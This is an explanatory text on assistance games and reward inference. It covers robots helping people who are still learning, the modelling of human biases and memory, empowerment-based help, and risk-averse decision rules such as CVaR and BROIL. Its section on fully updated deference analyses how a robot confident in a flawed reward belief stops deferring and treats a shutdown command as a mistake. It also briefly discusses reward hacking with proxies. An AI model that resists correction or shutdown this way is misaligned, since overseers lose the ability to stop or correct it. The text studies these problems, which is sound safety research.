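The same rule can fail forever with a person who is still learning. Suppose a familiar café is always worth 0.5, and a new one is worth 1 on 70% of visits and nothing on the rest. If the first visit to the new café goes badly, a person who always prefers the best average so far will ask for the familiar one. Once the robot goes along with this, neither of them tries the new café again, and they lose 0.2 per visit on average from then on. The robot counts every further request as new evidence, even though all the requests result from one bad visit.

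A better robot makes the person try each option from time to time, but less and less often, and otherwise chooses the option they have requested most often. Chan and colleagues prove that this robot's average loss per round shrinks to zero if the person most often requests the option with the best average reward so far.

They also trained robots by reinforcement learning to help simulated people with five learning strategies. The table gives the change in total reward compared with no help:

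| How the person chooses | Robot with the right model | Robot that assumes the person already knows |
|---|---|---|
| Usually takes the best option so far, sometimes a random one | +2.13 | −3.95 |
| Repeats an option after a reward, switches after none | +3.75 | −1.97 |
| Takes each option with the probability that it is the best | +0.60 | −0.19 |
| Favours options that might still turn out well | +2.43 | +1.28 |
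| Learns almost optimally | −0.71 | −1.50 |

When the robot ignored the fact that the person was still learning, four of the five people did worse than they would have alone. The problem starts with the robot's belief about the rewards. For three of the five people, a robot that assumed the person already knew the rewards had a less accurate estimate of them after only five requests than its prior.

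A robot can also fail when it models the wrong kind of learning. The person in the first row benefited only from the robot trained for their exact learning strategy, and every other robot did harm. But the robot trained for the first person also helped the people in the next three rows, so some models are more robust to errors than others.

A robot can sometimes help a poor learner more easily than a good one. Someone who repeats an option after a reward and switches after no reward learns poorly alone, but the robot can infer the last reward from each request. With the robot's help, this person's regret fell to 3.5, close to the 3.2 of the best learner without help.

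To plan exactly, the robot would need a belief about what the person has seen as well as about the rewards. Chan and colleagues avoided this by training a neural network with a memory of earlier rounds. They used simple programs in place of people, and they call for research on how real people learn.

### Adding biases to the belief

Instead of assuming a human model, the robot can treat the model as one more unknown. Let $\psi$ stand for anything besides the reward that shapes the person's behaviour, such as their reliability, a habit or a poor memory. The belief then covers pairs:

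$$b'(\theta,\psi) \propto b(\theta,\psi)\, \pi_H(a_H \mid s,\theta,\psi).$$

A robot that is unsure how careful a person is can use the consistency of the person's steps to judge how much weight to give them as evidence. Suppose the robot at the bench thinks a ratio of 1.5 and a ratio of 9 are equally likely, where 9 describes a careful person. Three steps to the left raise its belief in A to 0.94 and its belief that the person is careful from 0.5 to 0.72. If one of the three steps goes right instead, its belief in A is only 0.68, and its belief that the person is careful drops to 0.27.

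The advising assistant's simulated users in *Zero-Shot Assistance in Sequential Decision Problems* first choose their own action according to the Boltzmann model. They then switch to the recommended action with a probability that depends on how much better it looks to them.

In one task, the user decides how much of three products to make each day. Some users overestimate demand and others underestimate it, and the assistant has to infer by how much. Over 50 days, the average rewards were:

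| Assistant | Reward |
|---|---|
| None | 123.7 |
| Assumes that users underestimate demand | 173.3 |
| Assumes no bias | 175.5 |
| Assumes that users overestimate demand | 179.9 |
| Infers the bias | 185.5 |

Most of the benefit came from having an assistant at all. An assistant that assumed no bias added 51.8 points, and inferring the bias added another 10, a statistically significant gain.

In the other task, the user picks sights for a day trip from a list of 100. About half of the users refuse to consider any sight more than 500 metres from their current route. After two interactions, the assistant could identify which users had this bias with 95% accuracy, but this improved the trips significantly only after 11 interactions, when users had already added the good sights nearby. The assistant also assumed that all users were equally reliable. Their true reliability varied by a factor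 of four, but this error did not affect the quality of the assistant's help.

Planning was slow, taking about ten hours of processor time for a day-trip run with 30 interactions, or 20 minutes per interaction. A planner that knew the true reward and made every choice itself needed about an hour and a quarter for the whole trip. Accounting for the user's bias added little time, since an assistant that assumed no bias took just as long. Most of the time probably went into predicting how different users would react to each recommendation.

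Memory is harder to add to the robot's model of the human because its contents change at every step. In *More Than Irrational*, a simulated user looks at an object in one room and must then walk to whichever end of a corridor has the same object. At each step, the user may forget what they saw. Users with a perfect memory look once and then go. Those with a 40% chance of forgetting look for longer, and those with a 70% chance turn back to check. A robot that assumed a perfect memory might conclude that a user who turns back wants something in the first room.

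The program infers the chance of forgetting from the user's movements. Its average error fell by 90% within 45 steps and was 0.0087 after 100 steps, on a scale from 0 to 1. With $|S|$ possible states, an exact calculation after $t$ steps would take time proportional to $|S|^t\, t!$. At $t = 10$, the factorial alone is 3.6 million. The program instead tracks a fixed number of sampled memories, so the work per update grows only in proportion to $t$. It needs a separate policy, trained beforehand, for each of 11 rates of forgetting.

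An assistant that used these estimates rarely interrupted users with good memories. It gave moderately forgetful users more reminders, and it told the most forgetful ones directly where to go, because they would have forgotten a reminder immediately. However, this assistant knew the user's goal from the start, which makes a poor memory much easier to infer.

Armstrong and Mindermann showed in 2018 that observations of a person's behaviour can't always separate their biases from their reward. Someone who always steps left may want part A or may just have a habit, and the robot can favour one explanation only through its prior.

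The designer also has to decide what counts as a bias. A tourist who refuses distant sights might be reluctant to change their first plan, or might dislike walking. One version of the day-trip assistant could change the route directly, which let it add sights that a biased user would have refused. This helps a tourist who is reluctant to change plans, but it overrides the preference of one who dislikes walking.

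### When the true reward is not on the list

Adding more biases to the belief can't make up for a missing reward hypothesis. In the earlier case, the person wants part C, but the robot's list has only A and B. Part C is straight ahead, so the person steps left and right equally often, while the robot still uses the probabilities 0.6 and 0.4.

The belief drifts away from 0.5 because each step multiplies or divides the odds by 1.5, and chance imbalances between left and right build up. After 100 steps, the robot is more than 90% sure of A or of B in about 62% of cases, and in all of those cases it is wrong.

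A robot does better if it also considers that the steps might be random. The evidence will eventually favour that explanation, and the belief in A will return towards 0.5. The robot then has a reason to ask, but asking won't help if "A" and "B" are the only answers it can understand.

The assistant's model of the user was wrong in the day-trip task. Its belief covered 1,024 sampled combinations of interests and spending limits, but 20 topics alone allow more than a million sets of interests. Late in the runs, its uncertainty was low even though its error was high. Users could still turn down bad recommendations, a safeguard that is missing when a robot acts on its own.

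### Fully updated deference

The off switch is meant to provide this safeguard, since a robot that is unsure about the reward has a reason to let a person stop it. But the LessWrong entry on *updated deference* argues that this reason disappears once the robot has learned what it can by observing people. Astral Codex Ten's *CHAI, Assistance Games, And Fully-Updated Deference* (2022) presents the argument as a reply by MIRI, Eliezer Yudkowsky's organization, to the assistance games of Stuart Russell's group at Berkeley. It can be set out in four premises:

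1. The robot defers because the person's decisions tell it something about the reward.
2. The robot also learns about the reward by watching, so over time these decisions have less left to tell it.
3. Deferring takes time, and people sometimes decide wrongly. Once their decisions carry too little information to make up for this, the robot expects more reward from acting alone.
4. By then the robot's belief may still be wrong, because its prior or its human model was wrong.

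A robot can therefore stop accepting correction while it still needs it. Even if the robot is uncertain about the reward, it has no reason to wait if it expects that the person can't resolve that uncertainty.

After the person takes three steps to the left, the overconfident robot at the bench can bring part A at once or wait for the person to decide, which they do correctly 95% of the time. It values acting at 9.97 and waiting at 9.49, so it acts. With the correct belief of 0.77 that the person wants part A, acting is worth 5.43 and waiting is worth 7.21. If the person reaches the off switch anyway, the robot is still 97% sure that they want part A and treats the command as a mistake, although the correct probability is 15%.

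*Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework* (Carey, 2017) gives examples where errors in the robot's set of reward functions remove its incentive to obey a shutdown command. Astral Codex Ten illustrates the problem with an AI that is meant to serve human preferences but plans to fill the universe with paperclips in people's favourite colour. It isn't sure which colour that is, so it has an incentive to watch people and ask them. But if all its hypotheses are about colour, it can't learn from people's protests that they don't want the paperclips.

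The forum post *Am I understanding the problem of fully updated deference correctly?* calls learning people's true utility function the easy step, since even a permanently misaligned agent would try to learn it for its own purposes. A robot that asks people many questions may therefore still not stop when told to.

The reply that a robot should stop deferring once it knows better works only if its model of the human is right. If the overconfident robot's model were right, the robot would bring the wrong part only once in 730 times, while the person would make the wrong decision once in 20. The disagreement is therefore about the fourth premise and how far designers can trust the prior and the human model they have written.

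Another solution is to keep the robot uncertain about what the person wants. If it thinks there is a 10% chance that the person has changed their mind since the last delivery, its belief in A starts at no more than 0.9. Asking is then worth 9 and bringing part A is worth 8, so the robot keeps asking. At a 4% chance it stops asking, because bringing part A is worth 9.2. The designer has to choose this probability and may get it wrong, like any other part of the model.

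Making the robot assume that nobody ever presses the off switch by mistake doesn't help much, because the benefit of waiting still shrinks as the robot becomes more certain. At a belief of 0.999, that benefit is only 0.014 points.

Carey suggested looking for systems that obey shutdown commands under weaker assumptions, for example as long as one small, verified part of the program works. Deference would then no longer have to follow from the robot's belief about the reward function. That seems sensible to me as a design principle for a robot whose belief might be badly wrong, but the designer would still have to work out what the verified part must do.

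### What if there is no true reward function?

These arguments all assume that a true reward function exists. Spizzirri (2026) argues in *The Specification Trap* that there may not be one, drawing on the philosopher Isaiah Berlin's view that values such as liberty, equality and mercy often have no common measure. A reward function gives every outcome a number and therefore ranks any two of them. In an assistance game, the robot's belief can represent uncertainty about which reward function is true, but not about whether one exists.

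Suppose an elderly person can't decide between a home robot that keeps them safer and one that leaves them more independence, and chooses each about half the time. Under the Boltzmann model, this means the two robots are equally good, so any small advantage should determine which one the person prefers. If the safer robot also made slightly better tea, the person should prefer it, but most people would still be torn.

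Spizzirri adds that a choice may express a deep commitment, a passing whim, a wish to conform or a misunderstanding, and that the recorded choice looks the same in every case. A robot could include some of these in $\psi$, but it would still need to know which ought to count towards the reward, and it can't learn that from behaviour alone.

Designers can keep several objectives separate instead of adding them up. Spizzirri considers this an improvement, but points out that the robot must still choose an action. It has to weigh the objectives against each other, choose arbitrarily or ask the person every time, and asking every time isn't practical for a system that makes many decisions. People face the same problem, yet they manage to choose between safety and independence without a common measure. A robot that asked only when the person would be torn between objectives might be good enough.

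The objection also matters less for narrow tasks. Spizzirri accepts that a fixed specification is often adequate for a tool with a limited job and outside supervision. Someone who needs part A probably does have a reward function good enough for that task. The proposed alternative is a system whose values develop through continuing interaction. No such system exists yet, and Spizzirri leaves open whether anyone can build one.

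### Helping without inferring a reward

An assistant can avoid some of these problems by not inferring rewards at all. *Learning to Assist Humans without Inferring Rewards* (2024) trains an assistant to increase the person's influence over the future. It measures this influence, which it calls effective empowerment, by

$$\mathcal{E} = \mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{t=0}^{\infty} \gamma^t\, I\big(a_H^t;\, s^+ \mid s_t\big)\right].$$

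Here $s^+$ is the state at some random later time, and $I$ is the mutual information, or how much the person's action helps to predict that state. Suppose two buttons open two different drawers, and the person presses each half the time. Knowing which button they pressed gives one bit of information about which drawer will open. If a fault makes both buttons open the same drawer, knowing the button gives no information. An assistant that repairs the fault increases the person's empowerment without knowing what they want from either drawer.

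The paper proves that, over a long enough horizon, the square root of the empowerment is at most a constant times the person's average reward, so high empowerment guarantees a minimum average reward. But the proof relies on assumptions about rewards that the method was meant to avoid. It assumes that the person follows the Boltzmann model and that their possible rewards are spread evenly over all states of the world, so the average includes many goals that nobody has.

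The assistant was tested with simulated cooks in the video game Overcooked, where two players prepare meals together. The average scores in three kitchens were:

| Kitchen | Empowerment | Reward inference | Random actions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Asymmetric Advantages | 72.0 | 60.3 | 59.4 |
| Coordination Ring | 8.4 | 6.0 | 6.0 |
| Cramped Room | 91.3 | 39.2 | 69.3 |

Empowerment outperformed reward inference in all three kitchens, but the reward-inference baseline was weak. It scored within a point of random actions in two kitchens and much worse than random in the third. The baseline also recovered a reward from learned Q-values rather than planning with a belief over rewards, so the comparison provides little evidence about robots that hedge or ask questions. Stronger evidence for empowerment comes from the later coding assistant of Ellis and colleagues, which real users preferred to an alternative.

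The method requires observing the person's actions and learning by trial and error, and its designer must decide whose influence to increase when several people are affected. The measure can also miss help that matters. If a person always does the same thing in a given situation, their action carries no information, so their effective empowerment at that moment is zero. For example, someone who always opens the left drawer because it holds exactly what they need would seem to have no influence.

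People also give up options on purpose. The paper's example is a family that decides to have a child and then has far fewer places to go on holiday. An assistant that only tried to keep their options open would have a reason to discourage them from having the child.

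## Guarding against bad outcomes instead of averaging

Suppose the robot at the workbench has watched for longer and now gives part A a probability of 0.95. Bringing part A has an expected reward of $0.95 \times 10 - 0.05 \times 10 = 9$, while the tray still earns 6, so a robot that maximizes expected reward brings part A. One time in twenty, it hands over the wrong part and loses 10. A designer who finds that unacceptable can keep the belief and change the decision rule.

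### Other rules for the same belief

The *worst-case* rule scores each action by its lowest reward across the hypotheses the robot still considers possible. *Minimax regret* picks the policy whose largest regret across these hypotheses is smallest. *Optimizing Minimax Regret in Uncertain MDPs with Small Sets of Policies* (2026) studies this second rule.

Two other rules come from finance and use the probabilities. The *value at risk* (VaR) at the 10% level is the highest reward that the robot reaches or exceeds with a probability of at least 90%. The *conditional value at risk* (CVaR) at the same level is the average reward over the worst 10% of outcomes. If the robot brings part A, half of that worst 10% are wrong deliveries and half are right ones, so its CVaR is 0.

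| Rule | Part A | Part B | Tray | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expected reward | 9 | −9 | 6 | Part A |
| Worst case | −10 | −10 | 6 | Tray |
| Largest regret | 20 | 20 | 4 | Tray |
| VaR, 10% level | 10 | −10 | 6 | Part A |
| CVaR, 10% level | 0 | −10 | 6 | Tray |

The worst-case and regret rules would still choose the tray at a belief of 0.999999. They differ when every choice turns out badly under some hypothesis. If the robot also considered it possible that every delivery loses 20, all three deliveries would have a worst case of −20, and the worst-case rule could not rank them. Every delivery has zero regret under that hypothesis, so minimax regret would still pick the tray.

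VaR ignores how bad the bad outcomes are. If the wrong part lost 1,000 points, the VaR of bringing part A would still be 10. CVaR does respond to the size of the loss, and its level $\alpha$ sets how cautious it is. At $\alpha = 1$ it equals the expected reward, and as $\alpha$ shrinks it approaches the worst case. With a belief of 0.95, the robot brings part A if $\alpha$ is above 0.25. (Some papers write $\alpha$ for the share of outcomes outside the tail, so their 0.9 is the 0.1 used here.)

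Adding a constant to every reward under one hypothesis can change which option the worst-case and CVaR rules choose, but not which one has the highest expected reward. If every reward under B rises by 100, part A earns 10 or 90 while the tray earns 6 or 106. Part A now has the better worst case and CVaR, so the robot brings it under either rule. The robot can't learn from the person's behaviour whether to add the 100, because adding a constant to every option's reward doesn't affect how the person chooses in the Boltzmann model. Regret avoids this problem by comparing each reward with the best available under the same hypothesis, although it still depends on the scale of the rewards.

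### How much could this policy lose?

A robot can use these measures to check a policy it already has. Brown and Niekum (2017), in *Efficient Probabilistic Performance Bounds for Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, bound the loss of any policy, given some demonstrations:

1. Sample reward functions from the posterior, with the absolute values of their weights adding up to 1.
2. For each sample, compute the value of the best policy minus the value of the policy under test.
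3. Sort these losses and read off a high one, such as the 95th percentile.

A finite sample may misplace the percentile, so the method uses a loss slightly further up the list. With 1,000 independent samples, it would use the 961st loss instead of the 950th to be 95% confident of not underestimating the percentile.

They tested the bound on 200 random grids of 81 squares. The average bound was 0.94 with one demonstration and 0.13 with nine, and the true loss was below the bound in 98% of cases. An older bound by Syed and Schapire gave 142.59 and 47.53, and would need 23,146 demonstrations to reach 0.94. No policy in this task can lose more than 10, so the older bound is uninformative until there are about 200 demonstrations. But the new bound, unlike the older one, depends on a posterior. When the demonstrator acted at random 20% of the time and the robot assumed near-perfect choices, the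 new bound was often below the true loss.

In a driving simulator, Brown and Niekum ranked three policies after a single demonstration of safe driving:

| Policy | Collisions | 95% VaR bound on loss | Worst-case bound on loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Avoids cars, prefers the right lane | 0 | 0.85 | 5.51 |
| Stays on the road, ignores cars | 13.65 | 1.09 | 1.93 |
| Stays on the road, tries to hit cars | 42.75 | 2.44 | 4.11 |

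The worst-case bound ranks the safe driver last. It allows for any reward function, however unlikely, including one that depends only on lanes. The demonstrator changed lanes at random, so a driver who keeps to the right looks very different from the demonstration. A collision takes up few time steps, so it has little effect on the comparison.

### Weighing the average against the tail

Choosing a policy to maximize VaR is NP-hard, but CVaR is much easier to optimize. Brown, Niekum and Petrik (2020), in *Bayesian Robust Optimization for Imitation Learning*, combine it with expected reward. Their method, BROIL, finds the policy that maximizes

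$$\lambda\, \mathbb{E}_{\theta \sim b}[\rho(\pi,\theta)] + (1-\lambda)\, \mathrm{CVaR}_\alpha[\rho(\pi,\theta)],$$

where $\rho(\pi,\theta)$ is the expected return of policy $\pi$ if $\theta$ is true, and $\lambda$ lies between 0 and 1. At the workbench, with $\alpha = 0.1$, part A scores $9\lambda$ and the tray scores 6. The robot therefore brings the tray when $\lambda$ is below 2/3.

For a belief made of samples, the following form of CVaR turns the whole problem into a linear program:

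$$\mathrm{CVaR}_\alpha[\rho] = \max_\sigma \Big( \sigma - \frac{1}{\alpha} \sum_\theta b(\theta)\, \max(0,\, \sigma - \rho(\pi,\theta)) \Big).$$

For part A, the best $\sigma$ is 10, which gives $10 - (0.05 \times 20)/0.1 = 0$, as before. The program's other unknowns are the expected discounted number of times the robot takes each action in each state. Returns are linear in these numbers, so a standard solver solves problems with thousands of states in a few hundred seconds on a laptop. *Policy Gradient Bayesian Robust Optimization for Imitation Learning* (2021) extends the method to continuous states and unknown transition probabilities.

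In one test, a factory had to decide when to replace the parts of a machine that passes through four stages of wear. Doing nothing was cheap on average, but its cost had a long tail that grew as the machine aged. The policy never replaced anything with $\lambda = 1$, but with $\lambda = 0$ and a tail of 1%, it always replaced the parts in the last stage and sometimes in the two stages before it.

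"Sometimes" here means that the policy randomizes. *Robust Markov Decision Processes* (2026) also gives a worst-case problem in which the best policy chooses at random. The workbench example shows why. Without the tray, bringing either part has a worst case of −10, but choosing between them by coin toss earns 0 on average under both hypotheses, even though the person still gets the wrong part half the time. A rule based only on the expected return under each hypothesis protects against a wrong belief about the reward, but not against unlucky outcomes.

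The second test had one demonstration, which avoided red squares but did not show how bad they were. The robot then started from a place where the shortest way out led through red. Brown and colleagues compared two versions of the method at $\lambda = 0$ that had the same belief and differed only in their reference point. The version that guarded against a low total return took a shortcut through one red square, because white squares probably carried a penalty too and the detour crossed many of them. The other guarded against a low return relative to the demonstrator's and avoided red entirely.

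Both versions did better than two earlier methods on the worst outcomes. But Brown and colleagues scored every policy against the same belief BROIL used for planning, so the tests don't show how well BROIL does when that belief is wrong.

### Terrain that the designer never considered

*Inverse Reward Design* (Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues, 2017) applies a cautious rule to reward functions written by a designer. In its example, a designer named Alice wants a robot to reach a target quickly and stay off the grass. She tests her reward function $\tilde\theta$ on maps of dirt and grass, but the robot later encounters lava. The function includes a weight for lava, which Alice never had a reason to check.

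The robot therefore treats the written reward as evidence about the true one:

$$P(\tilde\theta \mid \theta) \propto \exp\big(\beta\, \theta \cdot \tilde\phi\big).$$

Here $\tilde\phi$ lists the average feature totals that a robot following $\tilde\theta$ collects on the test maps. A written reward is likely if it leads to behaviour on those maps that is good under the true reward. No test map contains lava, so every possible lava weight explains Alice's choice equally well, and the belief about the lava weight stays as wide as the prior.

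Averaging over the belief ignores the robot's uncertainty about the reward. Suppose crossing the lava saves 2 points compared with going around, and the lava is equally likely to be worth 10 or −10. Crossing then gains 2 points on average, so the robot crosses. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues instead sample reward functions from the belief and choose the path with the highest worst-case reward, which here means going around.

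In the experiments, the test maps were 70% dirt and 30% grass, and the later maps were 5% lava. The cautious robot entered lava much less often than one that took the written reward literally, even when it had no lava feature and saw only 50 raw measurements per square. Both robots did worse when a classifier first labelled each square as dirt, grass or target. The literal robot did worse because the classifier could mistake lava for the target. The cautious robot's inference was harder because the written reward was no longer a linear function of the raw measurements.

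The planner worked better when it took the worst sampled reward separately at each step instead of once for the whole path, because a single sample no longer had to assign low rewards to every kind of terrain. The planner also needed a reference point, and the best one tested set the reward for the average behaviour on Alice's maps to zero under every hypothesis.

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues point out that the same robot would also drive round a giant pot of gold. Part of the trouble is that the prior doesn't reflect people's knowledge that unfamiliar terrain is more often bad for a robot than good. If the prior gave the lava a 70% chance of being worth −10, crossing it would average −2, and a robot that maximized expected reward would also go round it.

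*Risk-averse Batch Active Inverse Reward Design* (2023) subtracts the variance of the reward from its average. While its robot was still unsure of the reward, it took very safe routes that earned much less. Subtracting the variance also makes the ranking of options depend on the reward's units. At the workbench, part A scores $9 - 19 = -10$, which is lower than the tray's score. If every reward were a tenth as large, part A would score $0.9 - 0.19 = 0.71$, which is higher than the tray's 0.6.

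A recent method does without a belief altogether. Liu, Sun and Zheng (2026), in *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies*, assume only that the true reward has a correlation of $r$ with the written one on the states and actions of some trusted reference policy. They then look for the policy that does best under the worst such reward. With both rewards scaled to have a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1 under the reference policy, they prove that the new policy's true improvement is at least

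$$r\,G - \sqrt{1-r^2}\,\sqrt{\chi^2 - G^2}.$$

$G$ is the new policy's average written reward, and $\chi^2$ measures how much its visits to states and actions differ from the reference policy's. If $G = 1$, the bound is positive when $\chi^2$ is below 2.78 for $r = 0.8$, or below 1.19 for $r = 0.4$. The weaker the correlation, the closer the robot must stay to the reference policy to keep the bound positive. In states and actions the reference policy never visits, the worst-case reward can be arbitrarily bad.

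Liu and colleagues compared their method with ORPO, which optimizes the written reward with a penalty for leaving the reference policy, in five environments that included traffic control and a pandemic simulation. Their policies performed better in the worst case. In the traffic and pandemic tasks, they also had higher and steadier average rewards over 1,000 sampled reward functions at most levels of correlation. A version of the method that assumed a known list of features lost some of its advantage when the true reward depended on a feature outside the list. Liu and colleagues know of no principled way to choose $r$, so the designer still has to decide how cautious to be.

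### Does the reward already include the caution?

A reward function is supposed to express how the person weighs gains against losses. If the right part really earns 10 and the wrong part really loses 10, bringing the tray at a belief of 0.95 earns the person 3 points less on average than bringing part A. Over 100 deliveries with independent mistakes, the tray would come out ahead only if part A were wrong more than 20 times, and the robot expects it to be wrong five times. A designer who still wants the tray may think the wrong part loses more than 10. If it lost more than 70, a robot maximizing expected reward would choose the tray.

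The reason for extra caution is that the numbers may be wrong. Mistakes about the reward are often not independent. If all 100 deliveries are based on the same wrong belief, all 100 are wrong. The probability of 0.95 may also be too high, and expected reward favours part A only if the true probability is above 0.8.

CVaR gives a margin for this kind of error. At the 10% level, it equals the lowest expected reward under any belief that makes each outcome at most ten times as likely as the robot thinks. For part A, the worst such belief raises the probability of B from 0.05 to 0.5, which makes the expected reward 0. This margin would not have stopped the overconfident robot that was 99.9% sure of part A when it should have been 77% sure. That robot understated the probability of B by a factor of about 170, and its CVaR for part A was still 9.7. CVaR also can't protect against a hypothesis that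 the robot gives zero probability, because ten times zero is zero.

CVaR can also make the robot more sensitive to errors in the belief. *Statistical robustness and time consistency in risk averse optimization* (Shapiro and Li, 2026) shows that an arbitrarily small change to the probabilities can move CVaR by any amount, as it can move an average. If someone adds a hypothesis with a probability of 0.001 under which bringing part A loses 10,000, the expected reward of part A falls from 9 to −1 and its CVaR falls from 0 to −100, while its VaR stays at 10. The right response depends on whether the new hypothesis is a real danger or a mistake in the prior, and the decision rule doesn't distinguish the two. Small probabilities of large losses are also the hardest part of a belief to check against experience.

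Caution therefore makes most sense when the designer suspects the belief is wrong in a known direction and a safe option like the tray gives up little reward. It is a poor substitute for including the dangerous hypotheses in the prior.

### Plans that the robot abandons

An expected-reward plan made at the start still looks best when the robot reaches its later steps, but a CVaR plan may not. Suppose the robot, with its belief of 0.95, is about to hear which part the person needs without losing any reward, and answers are right 90% of the time. It now applies CVaR to the reward it will actually receive, so a misheard answer counts as a bad outcome.

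If the robot brings part A after hearing "A" and the tray after hearing "B", it delivers the wrong part with probability 0.005. The worst 10% of outcomes then average 5.2, so by this measure the robot should plan to ignore the answer and bring the tray. But with probability 0.86 it hears "A", and its belief that A is the right part rises to 0.994. The worst 10% of outcomes for part A now average 8.8, so the robot abandons its plan and brings part A. Judged from the start, the answer has made things worse, and the robot would have preferred to deliver the tray before hearing it. A robot that maximizes expected reward never expects to do worse by receiving free information.

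An agent can also abandon a gamble it had planned to take. *Two steps to risk sensitivity* (Gagne and Dayan, 2021) describes an agent that receives 2 with probability 0.9 and otherwise must choose between 0 for certain and a gamble that yields 1 with probability 0.9 and −2 otherwise. At the start, the CVaR at the 10% level is 0.7 if the agent plans to gamble and 0 if it plans to take the certain option, so it plans to gamble. If it reaches the choice, however, the gamble's CVaR is −2, so it takes the certain 0 instead.

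One remedy is to change the level along the way so that the agent keeps to its first plan. In this example, all the outcomes after the second choice belong to the original worst 10%, so the agent should use their plain average when it reaches that choice. In general, the right action then depends on more than the current state, and the planners described in *Risk-Sensitive and Robust Model-Based Reinforcement Learning and Planning* (2023) add the missing information to the state.

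The other remedy is to nest the measure. The robot computes CVaR at the last step, then takes the CVaR of those values one step earlier, and so on. *Bayesian Risk Markov Decision Processes* (2021) does this with a posterior that changes over time, which restores a Bellman equation. *Online Bayesian Risk-Averse Reinforcement Learning* (2025) applies CVaR to beliefs about both transitions and rewards. *Online Risk-Averse Planning in POMDPs Using Iterated CVaR Value Function* (2026) uses the nested measure in tree search, and its planners' bad outcomes were less severe than those of ordinary planners on standard test problems.

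Nesting compounds caution, since the worst 10% of the worst 10% is the worst 1%. In a longer version of their example, Gagne and Dayan find that a nested agent accepts a sure loss of 4 to avoid an extremely remote chance of losing 5. Shapiro and Li report that, among a broad class of measures that includes CVaR, only the expectation and the worst case give the same score to a whole task and to its nested steps, so no CVaR level between those two removes the conflict.

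### When caution prevents learning

Caution can also stop the robot from asking a question that would reduce the need for caution. In the earlier example with a belief of 0.6 and answers that are right 90% of the time, asking has an expected reward of 7, compared with 6 for bringing the tray. But the worst 10% of outcomes from asking are the wrong answers, which each earn −11, so a robot that applies CVaR to the reward it receives brings the tray without asking. It would ask only if answers were right more than 98.5% of the time, while a robot that maximizes expected reward would ask above about 84%.

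BROIL avoids this by applying CVaR to the expected returns under each hypothesis. Asking and following the answer has an expected return of 7 under both A and B, so its CVaR over hypotheses is also 7, and the robot asks. A designer who mainly fears a wrong reward function should therefore apply CVaR over the hypotheses. The drawback is that the robot averages over the chance of mishearing an answer instead of guarding against it.

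A simulation by Gagne and Dayan shows how caution can favour familiar options. An agent took one option for six trials and then could switch to a less familiar one. The first option stopped giving rewards after the seventh trial. An agent that compared averages switched on the tenth trial. The most cautious agent waited until the thirteenth because the unfamiliar option had a wider range of possible values.

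The robot can instead use its estimate of risk to decide what to ask. *Toward Probabilistic Safety Bounds for Robot Learning from Demonstration* (2017) gives the example of a hospital robot that lifts patients out of bed. If the bound on its loss is too high for a patient with a back injury, the robot asks an expert for more demonstrations until the bound is low enough. In *Risk-Aware Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2019), the robot requests demonstrations where the VaR of the loss is greatest.

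A large loss from one starting point may come from a mistake much later on the route, so a question at the start may teach the robot little. *PAC Apprenticeship Learning with Bayesian Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* proposes asking questions where the answers should reveal most about the robot's mistakes. The goal is a policy whose regret is below $\epsilon$ with probability at least $1-\delta$ under the belief. On 16 random grids of 100 squares with two starting points, a version that gave more weight to frequently visited squares met this standard within 50 questions, with $\epsilon$ and $\delta$ both set to 0.1. Its true regret was then zero, and the VaR method did worse. On smaller grids where the robot could start anywhere, the two methods did about equally well.

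The paper also proves an upper limit on the expected number of questions. For a grid of 100 squares, assuming four actions and a discount factor of 0.9, that limit is more than a trillion. The proof shows that asking will eventually be enough, but a designer would need experiments to know how long it takes. Both the proof and the experiments assume that the robot knows the demonstrator's $\beta$.
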